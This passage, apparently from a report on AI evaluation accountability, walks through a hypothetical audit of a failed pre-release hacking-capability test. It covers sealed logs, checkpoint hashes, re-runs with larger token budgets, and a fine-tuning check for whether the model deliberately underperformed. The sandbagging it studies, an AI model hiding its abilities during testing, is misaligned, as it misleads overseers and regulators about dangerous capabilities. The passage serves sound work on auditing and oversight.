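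A hypothetical case shows how the artifacts would work together. In January, a developer tests a version of its model without refusals or filters on 20 hacking tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. All 100 attempts fail, and the system card reports this. The developer releases the model on 1 March. On 1 August, users show it writing working exploits of the kind the test covered. The developer has already registered its test plan, sealed the tested checkpoint, and had an outsider timestamp the hashes of the logs. In January, an outside evaluator also saved sample answers from the production version of the model.

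The auditor starts with the plan and the logs. The plan called for 100 runs, and the archive contains 100 logs that match their hashes. Nobody has edited or removed any since January. However, the developer could have run the test privately before registering the plan.

Next, the auditor checks whether the product is the model that was tested. The checkpoint's hash matches the one in the logs, but the product's weights have a different hash because the developer rounds them to fewer bits. The product's answers are as close to the evaluator's saved answers as two sets of answers from the same model would be to each other. The product is therefore probably the same model, and rounding is unlikely to have given it a hacking ability.

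The logs are more informative. On two tasks, the target server never started, so ten of the attempts could not have succeeded. Thirty of the other 90 attempts hit the token limit, and 12 of those had already gained partial control of the target. None of this is in the system card. The auditor has good reason to suspect that the token limit caused some of the failures, but those attempts might have failed anyway.

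Only the checkpoint can settle that. The auditor runs it again on the 18 working tasks, five times each:

| Conditions | Successes in 90 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original harness, 2 million tokens (January) | 0 |
| Original harness, 2 million tokens (re-run) | 1 |
| Original harness, 10 million tokens | 14 |
| A harness with better memory, published in May | 41 |
| A much weaker model in the May harness | 2 |

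The single success in the re-run does not discredit the January result, because a model that succeeds once in 90 attempts on average will fail 90 times in a row about 37% of the time. The jump from 1 success to 14 is much harder to attribute to luck. If the attempts were independent, at least 14 of the 15 successes would fall in one particular condition by chance less than once in a thousand times.

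The testers could have set a limit of 10 million tokens in January, so the developer's elicitation was too weak. The May harness did not exist then, and it accounts for the further rise to 41. The weaker model's poor result in the same harness suggests that the harness does not contain the solutions.

The auditor also has to consider whether the model deliberately underperformed in January. Training a copy on a few solved exploit tasks raises its score only from 1 to 2 in the original harness. This is mild evidence against sandbagging, and it comes from a single training method.

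| Evidence | Supports | Rules out or weakens | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan and sealed logs | An intact record | Edited or deleted logs | Private runs before registration |
| Hashes and saved answers | The same model on sale | A swapped model | Effects of rounding and product settings |
| Run logs, tasks and scoring rules | A partly broken test, and warnings that nobody reported | Refusals as the main cause | Whether more tokens would have helped |
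| Checkpoint, original conditions | An honest but unlucky result | A false log | Why the users did so much better |
| Checkpoint, larger budget | Weak elicitation | New tools as the only cause | Whether the testers should have known |
| Checkpoint, newer harness | Later tools as a further cause | A harness that contains the answers | What future tools will reveal |
| Brief extra training | Nothing | Sandbagging, but only slightly | An ability that this training failed to expose |
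| Review notes and messages | Oversight or concealment, depending on what they contain | The other one | Anything that staff did not write down |

This would be enough for a regulator to require larger budgets in future tests, a correction to the system card and a new test whenever better tools appear. The regulator could not yet punish anyone for concealment, because that depends on whether someone read the 30 cut-off logs before release and decided to leave them out. It would need the messages or the staff's accounts to find out.

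Each part of the diagnosis depends on a different safeguard. If the developer had deleted the checkpoint in May, the auditor would have had only the logs. The developer could then have blamed the new harness for everything, and nobody could have shown otherwise. Published hashes would have proved that the logs were genuine but could not have restored the checkpoint. If the developer had gone bankrupt in June, a copy held by a custodian or a government might have been the only one left. The best outcome would have been for an embedded evaluator to read the logs in January and ask for a larger budget before any customer had the model, although that evaluator could not have tried the May harness.

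The auditor may also be unable to recreate the original test conditions. If the January test gave the model internet access to look up documentation, the developer may no longer allow that. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access after its own incidents. The auditor could replace the internet with saved copies of the pages the model visited in January, but the model might look for different pages this time. If it failed the re-test, the cause might be a missing page rather than a lack of capability.

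The case would be harder if the old model had failed under every condition. The most likely explanation would then be that the tasks did not resemble what the users were doing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who considers it very difficult to make results apply outside the specific settings of a test. The January artifacts would then be of little further use, and the auditor would need the users' own records of their prompts, their tools and the product version they used.
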